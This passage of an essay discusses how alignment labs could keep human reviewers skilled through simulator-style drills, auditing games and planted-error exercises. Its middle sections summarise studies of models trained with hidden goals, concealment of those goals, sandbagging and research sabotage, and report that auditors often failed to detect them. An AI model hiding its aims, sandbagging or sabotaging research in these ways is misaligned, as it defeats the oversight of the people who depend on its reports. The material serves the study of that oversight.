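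The operators were partly following their training, which had stressed the danger of letting the system fill completely with water and had not prepared them for a leak that made the water level appear to rise. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, judged operator training greatly deficient. It also found that nobody had programmed their training simulator to reproduce what they faced that morning. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

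The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within the year to inspect plants and raise training standards. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and requalification. The resulting rules, which took effect in May 1987, introduced training and operating tests on simulators and allowed the NRC to examine operators itself instead of relying on the plant's assurances (Federal Register, 1994).

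At first, regulators did not trust simulators to replace experience at the plant. The Federal Register (2001) recounts earlier concerns about uncertain technology and the small number of simulators built to match a particular plant. The 1987 rules therefore required applicants to perform five significant manipulations on the real reactor. The NRC relaxed this requirement in 2001. Vick and Goodman's presentation on the change, *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 “Simulation Facilities”*, cites improved simulators and more than 14 years of successful experience with them.

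Plants also changed their emergency procedures after the accident. Operators previously had to diagnose what had happened in most cases, such as a broken pipe, and then find the procedure for that event. Under the new symptom-based procedures, they use the temperatures and pressures they can see to find the steps for keeping the core cool, even if they have misidentified the cause or don't know it.

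### Does simulator practice carry over to the real thing?

Researchers usually measure transfer from simulators by how much training time they save in the aircraft. In the early 1970s the psychologist Stanley Roscoe popularised a simple ratio:

transfer effectiveness = (aircraft hours needed without the simulator − aircraft hours needed after using it) ÷ simulator hours

For example, suppose students normally need ten hours in an aircraft to learn a manoeuvre, and five hours in a simulator cut this to seven. The ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour saved an average of 36 minutes of flying. If another five simulator hours saved one more hour in the air, the ratio for those extra hours would be 0.2. Roscoe argued that returns usually diminish in this way, so a high average ratio doesn't show that more simulator time is worthwhile.

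*Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) combined 26 experiments, most of them on military jet pilots. In more than 90% of the comparisons, people who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft did better than people who trained only in an aircraft. This is fairly strong evidence that people can learn to fly partly on the ground. But the experiments mostly measured how people learn a skill, so they do not show how well a session every six months maintains a skill people already have.

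Direct evidence on how well practice maintains skills is scarce, because no regulator would let an airline withhold recurrent training from a random half of its pilots. Fatal accident rates have fallen a long way since the 1950s, but RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing them. Weather forecasting, air traffic control and engines also improved, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of practice. US reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in the early 1980s, but the effect of practice is hard to isolate there too, because plants improved their equipment and procedures along with their training.

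Regulators have mostly relied on professional judgement. The NRC (1999) concluded that because a plant-specific simulator faithfully reproduces the plant in a controlled training programme, it can replace some on-the-job experience. Plant owners told the agency that simulators saved money and let trainees attempt a wider range of manoeuvres with more individual instruction. These are good reasons to use a simulator, but they don't show how operators later perform in an accident.

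### Rehearsed emergencies and surprising ones

The most useful test of a practice regime is whether people can handle an unexpected emergency. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three events that they had to practise regularly: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction). Each pilot faced the events both as presented in training and in less predictable circumstances, as they might occur on a real flight.

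The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another in the familiar versions, but less appropriately and with much more variation in the unexpected ones. The researchers suggested that the pilots had learned by rote. A pilot who knows before a check that an engine will fail during take-off gets plenty of practice in the response, but little in recognising the problem or choosing what to do about it.

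Another explanation is that surprise makes any task harder, however well people have practised. Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that airline pilots had more trouble following the steps for recovering from a stall when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. If surprise alone caused the difference, changing the training might achieve little.

A later experiment suggests that the form of training does matter. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator. One group's problems were predictable and varied little, while the other's were varied and unpredictable. When both groups faced a surprising new problem, the second group applied what they had learned more successfully. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, the study can't show how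 long the advantage lasts. It also tested control of an aircraft over a few minutes, which is very different from judging a research paper.

The results still count against some convenient exercises for reviewers. If a laboratory gives researchers an AI-written paper and tells them it contains a statistical error, they don't practise recognising the problem for themselves. An exercise closer to varied training would mix sound papers with papers containing different kinds of flaws, without telling reviewers which they have. Their scores would look worse, but high scores on predictable exercises may come mainly from knowing what to look for, as with the pilots' routine checks.

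### Nobody was checking how often pilots flew by hand

These regimes monitor some skills much more closely than others. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a January 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automated systems and fly by hand. It also found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually, and had not ensured that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying skills.

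This was three years after the FAA had advised airlines to encourage hand-flying. The auditors found that the agency could not tell whether its advice was working. Their findings don't show that pilots' skills were poor, because they examined the FAA's oversight and did not test pilots. The second alert cites the study of 747 pilots' retained skills, and the 2022 circular gives airlines more detailed guidance, but the FAA cannot learn from guidance alone how much pilots practise.

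An airline can count landings and test dates, and a pilot without the required landings and tests cannot legally fly. Time at the controls is harder to interpret, because five minutes in gusty wind with degraded displays may be better practice than an hour in calm air. A laboratory would face the same problem if it counted the days its researchers worked with their coding agents off, because a day spent renaming variables would count as much as a day spent finding out why an experiment had failed.

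### Which conditions alignment oversight can meet

Practice regimes in aviation and nuclear power depend on a known list of critical tasks, a realistic simulator, known right answers, an external examiner and consequences for failing. Alignment laboratories could meet most of these conditions for the routine parts of reviewing, but not yet for the failures they worry about most.

Nuclear plants can decide what operators should rehearse because they know what the job involves. Each plant draws its examination questions partly from a systematic analysis of operators' duties and partly from sources such as reports of past events, according to a copy of the rules on the legal website FindLaw. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent. A laboratory could write a reasonable list of tasks to practise for everyday reviewing, such as checking what a scoring program actually rewards and telling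 a real effect from the variation between identical runs. It would be much harder to list what reviewers should practise in case a highly capable model hides its aims from its developers for months, because nobody has observed that happen and there are no accident reports to work from.

Pilots and reactor operators also have to prepare for events that nobody has listed. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a set of recommendations on cockpit automation, calls for guidance on malfunctions that have no specific procedure. The symptom-based procedures introduced after the Three Mile Island accident serve a similar purpose. Alignment staff could rehearse responses that don't depend on knowing the cause of a problem. If two measures of a model's honesty disagree, for example, they could practice pausing the work that relies on those measures, preserving the records and getting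 a third measurement that doesn't share the same assumptions. However, engineers know which temperatures and pressures damage reactor fuel. Researchers don't yet know which signs reliably distinguish an honest model from one that is good at appearing honest, and a model that is good at appearing honest might produce no symptoms.

Exercises are easiest to make realistic for ordinary research mistakes, because a laboratory can reuse real ones. It could save the code, logs and draft conclusions from an experiment in which somebody found a serious mistake, then give them to reviewers who have not seen them. For hidden aims it would need a substitute, and the most obvious candidate is an auditing game, in which reviewers examine a model with a planted flaw. The owner of a reactor simulator can check it against the plant's actual or predicted behaviour, but researchers have no confirmed case of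 a highly capable model with hidden aims to compare with the planted one. The exercise could be realistic in every visible detail and still misrepresent hidden aims, as the simulator used before Three Mile Island misrepresented the reactor. It would also become outdated quickly, because a leading laboratory may release several models in the 18 months to two years between a reactor's refuellings.

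Examiners also need to know what a good performance looks like. They can measure whether a pilot held the assigned altitude or whether a reactor crew kept the simulated core covered with water. Alignment exercises built on planted errors or old mistakes have right answers too. But the most consequential judgements, such as whether ten experiments together show that a model is safe enough to release, have no answer an examiner can look up. For these, a laboratory could grade the parts it can check, such as whether a reviewer noticed that several of the experiments relied on the same assumption. Scoring reviewers by how closely they agree with senior staff would work less well, because it would reward them for sharing any mistake the senior staff make.

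Outside examination is less independent than it may sound. Airlines' own employees conduct many proficiency checks, and plants write and administer most requalification tests. Regulators provide the outside control by approving the programme, and they can step in. Airlines need the FAA's initial and final approval for their training, according to another part of the eCFR, and the NRC can demand copies of a plant's tests or examine the operators itself. The NRC also publishes criteria for writing and judging licence examinations, as the eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation* sets out. Laboratories could do something similar without waiting for a regulator, by letting an outside body choose some of the exercises and see all the scores. Some outside evaluators already examine AI companies' models and claims, but there is no published standard for what an alignment reviewer should be able to do, so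 an examiner would first have to help write one.

Consequences are the easiest condition to copy and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. A company can take away a reviewer's authority to approve results after a failed test, much as a failed check stops a pilot from flying, but this is fair only if the test is reliable. Suppose a skilled reviewer finds 80% of planted errors and a weak one finds 50%. If each test contains ten errors of similar difficulty and reviewers must find at least seven to pass, about one in eight skilled reviewers would fail and about one in six weak ones would pass. With only one planted error per test, a fifth of skilled reviewers would fail and half of the weak ones would pass.

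High stakes also give reviewers and managers a reason to make the exercises predictable, since reviewers want to pass and managers want to keep their staff. Airlines partly address this by reserving some simulator sessions for training, where a pilot who makes a mistake tries again instead of failing a check. A laboratory could run most of its exercises this way. If a reviewer fails a formal test, the laboratory could adapt the reactor operator's 40 supervised hours by having a colleague countersign the reviewer's approvals for a few weeks. This would be a minor inconvenience for a skilled reviewer who was failed wrongly, and it would ensure that a second person checks the results if the reviewer does lack the skill.

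## Can auditing games and planted errors serve as practice for alignment researchers?

Alignment researchers already have two exercises that resemble simulator training. Auditing games use models with planted flaws, and planted-error exercises use research with deliberate mistakes. So far, researchers have used both mainly to test how well auditing works, and it is much less clear whether either would keep people in practice.

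### How an auditing game works

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game. Developers often train a model by scoring its answers with a second model, called a reward model, which makes mistakes. A red team, the group that plants the flaw, gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes.

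To do this, the red team trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited errors it had read about but hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, the red team trained the model not to admit the goal.

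Four teams of researchers then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The three teams with fuller access all found the goal, one in about 90 minutes, and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and got the model to reveal more than it normally would. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

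Marks and colleagues wanted to test auditing methods, so it didn't matter which member of a team had the decisive idea. In a game meant as practice, each person would need a turn at forming hypotheses and designing checks, and someone would have to review the false leads with them afterwards. Players would need a series of models that get progressively harder to audit, with the same access to them that they have to models at work. Some of the models should be harmless, so that players have to decide whether there is a flaw.

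### Adding harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team made five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were harmless. A sandbagging model hides how capable it is, which could mislead people who test it for dangerous abilities. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to cause false alarms.

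The auditors, called the blue team, estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to assign at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every harmless one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

After a 40-hour trial round on simpler models, the blue team spent 160 person-hours on the final game and classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average.

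The analysis after the game showed that the blue team would probably have caught the sandbagger it missed if it had had time to train that model on a single correct example of the right task. This is more encouraging for practice, because a player who hears it afterwards learns about a specific check and how to divide up the hours. Taylor and colleagues also released an online demonstration that lets anyone play the auditor, which a laboratory could easily use as an introduction.

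### How often AI agents win

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives two reasons to have AI agents play auditing games instead of people: expert players are scarce, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Its agent found the hidden goal in the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixated on an early idea, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings.

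One model is too few to measure auditing skill. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. Haiku models were Anthropic's smallest, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

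The scores also depended heavily on how the red team had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The type of flaw matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent examining models with planted biases about patients found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. A reviewer's score may therefore improve from one quarter to the next only because the organisers chose an easier flaw.

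Human players can still contribute something that agents miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with two harmless models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. An AI auditor tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does similar audits for Anthropic's real releases then studied the results for up to two hours and identified all five models correctly.

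The AI auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. This was one expert playing one game against saboteurs that were fairly easy to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how reviewers in general would do. But people could use such games to practise reading raw evidence and noticing what a summary has left out.

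*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) describes a system that deliberately automates some auditing activities, has agents assist with others and reserves the rest for people. 71 auditors tried the system. A practice game could divide the work similarly, with people doing by hand the tasks the laboratory most wants them to stay able to do.

### Planting errors in research

Reviewers of automated research spend much of their time reading reports, code and logs, so an exercise with flawed research is closer to their daily work than an auditing game. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about its author's earlier paper, proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones too, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

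The author now thinks the plan "mostly doesn't work in its current form, for various reasons", but that a similar approach might be worth testing. The post doesn't list the reasons.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a whole collection of papers and a blue team looks for them with help from other agents. The aim would be to catalogue which errors get through and which review processes catch the most. A collection could also test whether reviewers notice when several papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, a skill they can't practise on one paper at a time.

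The closest experiment so far is in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026). A human researcher, standing in for a future AI saboteur, carried out ten safety projects honestly, then redid nine of them aiming for a wrong conclusion. Three of the nine were redone twice, for a total of 12 sabotaged projects. For each project they examined, the 25 auditors received the report, the code, a log of the work and AI-written audits. They had 90 minutes of working time, could run experiments and use AI agents, and knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

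The auditors did little better than guessing. When an audit of a sabotaged project was randomly paired with an audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), compared with 50% by chance. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have found one.

The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws. People and AI found some different flaws, and the human auditors caught one that no AI found even partially. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, but among the 15 who reported their experience, it had no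 clear link to success.

### What journal reviewers missed

Medical journals began running such experiments decades earlier. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reviews mentioned two weaknesses on average, and 16% mentioned none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no clear difference.

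In *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), Sara Schroter and colleagues then tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent them papers with planted errors. On the first paper after training, the trained reviewers found about three major errors on average, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group. Six months after training, the benefit was no longer clear.

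A second analysis of the trial, *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), gives the averages across all the groups. Of the nine major errors planted in each of the three test papers, reviewers found 2.6 in the first, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed most of them even with training.

These results are evidence against relying on an occasional workshop. They are weaker evidence against regular exercises, because the reviewers trained only once, for a short period, and did not practise repeatedly on exercises with answers. The reviewers were also volunteers who fitted reviewing around other jobs, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection. A laboratory can give its reviewers more time and ask them to keep looking after they find the first serious flaw.

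### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security plants fake threats in screeners' ordinary work. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software tells screeners the threat was fake if they report it, and shows them what they missed if they let the bag through. This gives them practice and feedback without leaving their posts, and managers can see how well screeners do when they aren't expecting a test.

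The fake threats also make a rare event more common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. In another of the group's laboratory experiments, short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. If serious flaws are rare in a laboratory's review queue, a few planted ones might help reviewers stay alert for the real ones.

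Saskia Koller, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues (2008) found that regular computer-based practice made screeners considerably better at spotting dangerous objects, and that some of the gain carried over to objects they had not practised on. But a screener spends seconds on each bag and sees hundreds in a day. If a research reviewer handles ten results a week and the laboratory plants one in every fifty, the reviewer will see only about ten planted results a year. At that rate, planted results work better as a check on attention than as practice, so most practice would have to come from separate sessions.

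Planting flawed research in real work also carries the risk that a colleague might build on a fake result before anyone withdraws it. Airports can easily avoid this risk because a fake bomb disappears from the screen within seconds. The laboratory would need to keep a private register of planted results and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided.

Reviewers should also agree to the scheme in advance, even if they don't know when the tests will come. In 2021, the Linux maintainers blocked contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed code without their consent.

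### How good the practice would be

The main advantage of both exercises is that somebody knows the answer, so players can learn within hours what they missed and which check would have revealed it. They can then try again on a new case the next day.

How much hands-on skill an exercise preserves depends on what the players do themselves. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors reported which tools they had found useful for 93 of the audits. They mentioned AI agents for 87 and long new experiments for only eight. Relying on agents is a sensible way to catch saboteurs, but if an agent suggests the hypotheses and runs the checks, the exercise mostly repeats the supervision that reviewers already do every day. Players should therefore work without AI help for at least part of each session. Auditing games probably exercise production skill more than reading flawed reports does, because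 players have to design tests and interpret unexpected behaviour.

Realism is a more serious weakness. There is no real case of hidden aims to copy, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find. Test conversations can also look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it was to distinguish an AI auditor's coding tests from real use. The tests had a "realism win rate" of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. A laboratory could use its own materials in the same way.

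Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes agents make, which is another reason to reuse agents' real mistakes where possible.

Exercises may also mislead reviewers about how common flaws are. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if auditors flagged projects at the same rates as in the study but only 1% of projects were sabotaged, 1.6% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged. A reviewer used to finding a flaw in every second case may raise far too many alarms at work. Organisers can reduce this problem by varying the share of flawed cases and sometimes including none. The problem also matters less for ordinary mistakes, which are presumably much more common than sabotage.

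Reusing planted flaws saves money but can make an exercise worthless, because players may already know them. The AuditBench models are free to download, and the paper lists all 14 behaviours. A player who had memorised the list and was allowed ten guesses would be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. The laboratory would therefore need new flaws, and somebody would have to check that training had produced each one. Automated training methods like those behind AuditBench make this cheaper. The models can also have faults that nobody planted, so referees need a way to credit players who find them.

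### A quarterly exercise

A laboratory could combine these methods in about 12 hours per reviewer each quarter. No study has established the best amount, so the hours below are a starting point for a trial.

| Part | Hours | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Short research packages | 4.5 | Working alone and without AI, judge six results in 45 minutes each; usually about half are flawed |
| Discussion | 1.5 | Compare answers and repeat the check that would have exposed each flaw |
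| Auditing game in pairs | 5 | Investigate a model that may be harmless, for three hours unaided and then two hours with agents |
| Discussion | 1 | Go through false leads, missed checks and the use of time |
| One planted result in the ordinary queue | Part of normal work | Review it without knowing that it is a test |

For each package, reviewers would give a probability that the conclusion is wrong, name the most likely flaw and describe a check that could prove them wrong. The laboratory could grade the probability with the Brier score, which Shenoy and colleagues also used:

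score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives an 80% chance of a flaw scores 0.04 if the result is flawed and 0.64 if it is sound. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The auditors in the sabotage study averaged 0.264, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

Reviewers should earn separate credit for naming the flaw. For example, a diagnosis that would lead to the right repair could earn one point, and a partial diagnosis half a point. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by being suspicious for the wrong reason. In the auditing game, the referee could also grade whether the pair tested their favourite explanation against an alternative, because a pair can investigate well and still fail, or succeed through a lucky guess.

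The laboratory might also have several people audit the same package separately. In the sabotage study, three 30-minute audits together scored 39% for identifying the major flaws, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute audit. That comparison assumes that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses afterwards, which reviewers could practise in the discussion.

### Whether players improve

No auditing-game study appears to have set out to measure whether alignment researchers improve with repeated play. The nearest evidence comes from Shenoy and colleagues, whose auditors completed between one and ten audits and learned the right answer after each. Their scores didn't improve with practice, but many auditors completed only a few audits and the projects varied in difficulty, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Taylor and colleagues' two rounds don't show whether practice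 helps either, because the second was deliberately harder and only one member of the blue team played in both.

A laboratory could get better evidence from its own exercises by preparing two sets of packages and randomly assigning half of the reviewers to start with each. After six months of regular practice, each group would review the other set. If both groups did better the second time, a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the improvement. A third group that reviewed both sets without the practice in between would help show whether practice caused the improvement.

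Individual scores would be too noisy for this. A reviewer who sees 12 flawed packages a year and has an even chance of catching each will typically score about 14 percentage points above or below 50% by luck alone. Averaging the scores of 20 such reviewers reduces this variation to about three points.

Even a clear improvement might only mean that reviewers had learned the organisers' habits. The laboratory would also have to check whether reviewers who improved in the exercises became better at catching mistakes in agents' real work. To do this, a second team would re-examine a random sample of the results those reviewers had approved.

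## What would it take to reserve alignment problems for unaided human work?

An auditing game lasts hours or days, and its organisers choose the question in advance. Players don't practise deciding what is worth investigating, or whether to abandon an approach after a week of failed experiments. A laboratory could give researchers that practice by reserving some problems for them to work on without AI.

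### Google DeepMind's proposal

The clearest written version of this idea is in a few paragraphs of *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper about how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that a system for allocating work should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would otherwise give to AI. They want to avoid a future in which people can delegate work but cannot accurately judge the outcome. They would also have experts explain their judgements or list in advance the ways something might fail (a pre-mortem).

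For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and assign tasks just beyond it. Agents might share the work or supply templates at first, then withdraw that help as the person improves. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch agents work. In many fields, people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the ones agents are likely to take over first.

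The proposal doesn't specify how often people should get these tasks, how long they should last, whether people may use AI on them or how to choose them. Elsewhere, though, the paper lists features that would help with the choice, such as how serious a failure would be, how easy the outcome is to verify and whether the effects are reversible. A lab could start with tasks that are safe to get wrong. Ease of verification is a less helpful guide, because the paper's example of hard-to-verify work is open-ended research, which is where researchers most need practice.

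### Live problems or solved ones

The lab must first decide whether to reserve unsolved problems or solved ones whose answers it withholds. Mathematicians showed how to withhold answers in early 2026 with First Proof, a test of AI models. They posed ten research questions that they had recently solved but whose answers they had kept secret (Harvard Gazette, 2026), and they encrypted the answers until 13 February. Scientific American described the questions as lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result.

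An alignment lab could set the same kind of test for people, and its agents' new results would give it plenty of questions to use. It might take a question that agents answered last month and give it, without their method or code, to a team that hasn't heard the answer. Somebody would need to check the agents' answer first, so that the lab doesn't grade the team against a wrong one.

| | Urgent live problem | Low-urgency live problem | Solved problem, answer withheld |
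|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, since nobody knows whether there is a good answer | Similar, with less pressure | Lower if the team knows that someone has found an answer |
| Feedback | Slow, and may never come | Slow, and may never come | Available as soon as the team finishes |
| Cost of delay | Possibly serious | Usually small | None |

Knowing that an answer exists is a large hint, because it gives people a reason to keep going. The lab could reduce this problem by including questions on which its agents found nothing.

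Comparing final answers may give the team little useful feedback on a solved problem, because the team and the agents can design different experiments and both be right. It would often be more useful to compare decisions, such as which explanation each side ruled out first and why it stopped. If the two sides reach opposite conclusions, someone has to find out which is wrong, because it could be the agents.

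Unsolved problems are hard to reserve for people. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematical problems and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. An alignment lab can keep its own agents away from a published question, but it can't stop anyone else's, and a rival may publish an answer while the lab's researchers are still working. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, contrasts mathematics, where a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it, with the board game Go, where people can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become. Practising on solved problems is more like Go, because researchers benefit from doing the work even though the answer is already known.

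### What "unaided" allows

A ban on all AI would be hard to obey and often pointless. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a researcher there could hardly run an experiment without AI-written libraries. Many alignment experiments also study AI models or use them to score answers. A more workable rule would depend on which skill the team is practising.

If the skill is experimental design, code completion does little harm, and an agent could even write the code from a detailed specification. The team should choose the question, controls and measurements itself, and interpret the results before any model comments on them. The specification would have to cover details such as how to count questions that a model refuses to answer. Otherwise the agent will decide, which may determine the result.

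For debugging practice, the team should switch off code completion and chat assistants, because an assistant that proposes a fix has usually diagnosed the bug too. Researchers could still use AI-written libraries, but they would read the code and documentation themselves instead of asking a model to explain them.

Literature searches are harder to decide on. The lab could allow search engines that list papers, since the researcher still does the reading, and forbid using a model to pick out the three most relevant papers, since that choice is part of the researcher's judgement. However, many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the list. Researchers can keep a model that scores answers as part of the apparatus if they check a sample of its scores by hand.

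### How long a block should last

Anthropic set an eight-hour limit for the human researchers it compared with its agents. That is long enough to practise having ideas, but researchers use much of their judgement later, when they decide whether to believe the first result and what to try next. A block of unaided work therefore needs time for several rounds of experiments.

Suppose setup takes two days and each round of designing, running and interpreting an experiment takes a day and a half. A three-day block would be too short for even one round. Five days would allow two rounds, and ten days would allow five. If the lab supplied working code and ready-made model organisms, so that setup took only half a day, the team could fit three rounds into five days. But it would lose some debugging practice, because a lot of things break during setup.

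Long blocks conflict with the finding that people remember more when they spread out their practice. A possible compromise is to work on the problem one day a week for ten weeks, leaving long training runs to finish in between. But on the other four working days, people would have access to agents that could solve the problem for them.

### Preventing quiet AI use

A researcher who has been stuck since the morning and knows that an agent could probably find the bug in minutes has a reason to cheat. The lab can provide machines without access to agents and log the use of its own models, but it can't do much to stop researchers from using other models on their phones.

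Software for detecting AI-written text would be a poor substitute. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor et al., 2026), a guide for astronomers, cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays by non-native English speakers. Newer tools may do better, but a lab would need a very reliable one before accusing a colleague.

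Ntampaka and colleagues would rather make it safe to admit using AI. They warn that without shared expectations, some people will experiment quietly and others will adopt AI because everyone else seems to be using it. They also point out that scientists who get a lot out of AI raise the output that groups expect of everyone. Someone who follows the rules of an unaided block will look slow by comparison, so managers should leave the block out of performance reviews. Researchers could then record any lapse, including what they asked the AI and what they learned from the answer, and the lab could treat the rest of the block as valid practice.

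### Who gives feedback to whom

Junior researchers need feedback while they can still change course. A senior colleague might look at their plan on the second day and ask what result would change their minds, without telling them what to do. Experienced researchers can usually wait until the end, then discuss the problem with whoever checked the agents' answer or with another team that worked on the same question.

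A pre-mortem is also useful here, even for a live problem with no known answer. On the first day, each person writes down what they think is most likely to go wrong, and the team can later compare these lists with what did go wrong.

Juniors can also review seniors' work, but they may hold back criticism. Tomašev and colleagues describe the authority gradient, a term from aviation for gaps in seniority or skill that keep people from voicing concerns. A lab could partly avoid this by collecting written comments before the discussion starts. Agents can join the review once the team has written its own conclusions, for example by searching the code for bugs that the team missed.

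### Who already works without AI

No AI laboratory is publicly known to reserve alignment problems for unaided work by its researchers. The nearest cases are the human baselines in Anthropic's experiments, which were meant to give the agents something to beat. For one baseline, two researchers spent a week on weak-to-strong supervision before the agents started. A lab that regularly reserved problems could get more of these baselines as a by-product.

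Most of the unaided work that people have described is voluntary. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, some engineers said they occasionally worked without Claude to stay sharp, even on problems they knew it could solve. So some people feel the need for practice, but the study didn't measure whether it helped. People may also drop these voluntary habits when they face deadlines.

Research groups have begun to write rules. Ntampaka and colleagues describe four deliberately exaggerated types of astronomy group, one of which puts training scientists ahead of producing papers. Its members generally attempt a task before consulting AI. Students might have to avoid AI code generation until they are fluent programmers, while experienced researchers may rely on it heavily. These rules protect newcomers from never-skilling but don't help a senior reviewer whose skills are fading. An alignment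 lab worried about both problems would also have to restrict its senior staff, who may be the least willing to accept restrictions.

Medical educators have suggested AI-free sessions for similar reasons. The Polish colonoscopy centres had something close to this, since their doctors worked without AI on some days. But those days weren't designed as practice, and the doctors' unaided detection rate still fell.

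In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) propose alternating assisted and unassisted work. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy ranged from 95% on a simple percentage to 48% on an optimisation problem. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who got it right.

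This is a reason to worry about how well people check AI's answers, but the study didn't test whether alternating helps. Hümmer and colleagues recruited whoever was available, had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. The sample was so small that one participant can move a result by four or five points.

### What mathematicians have asked for

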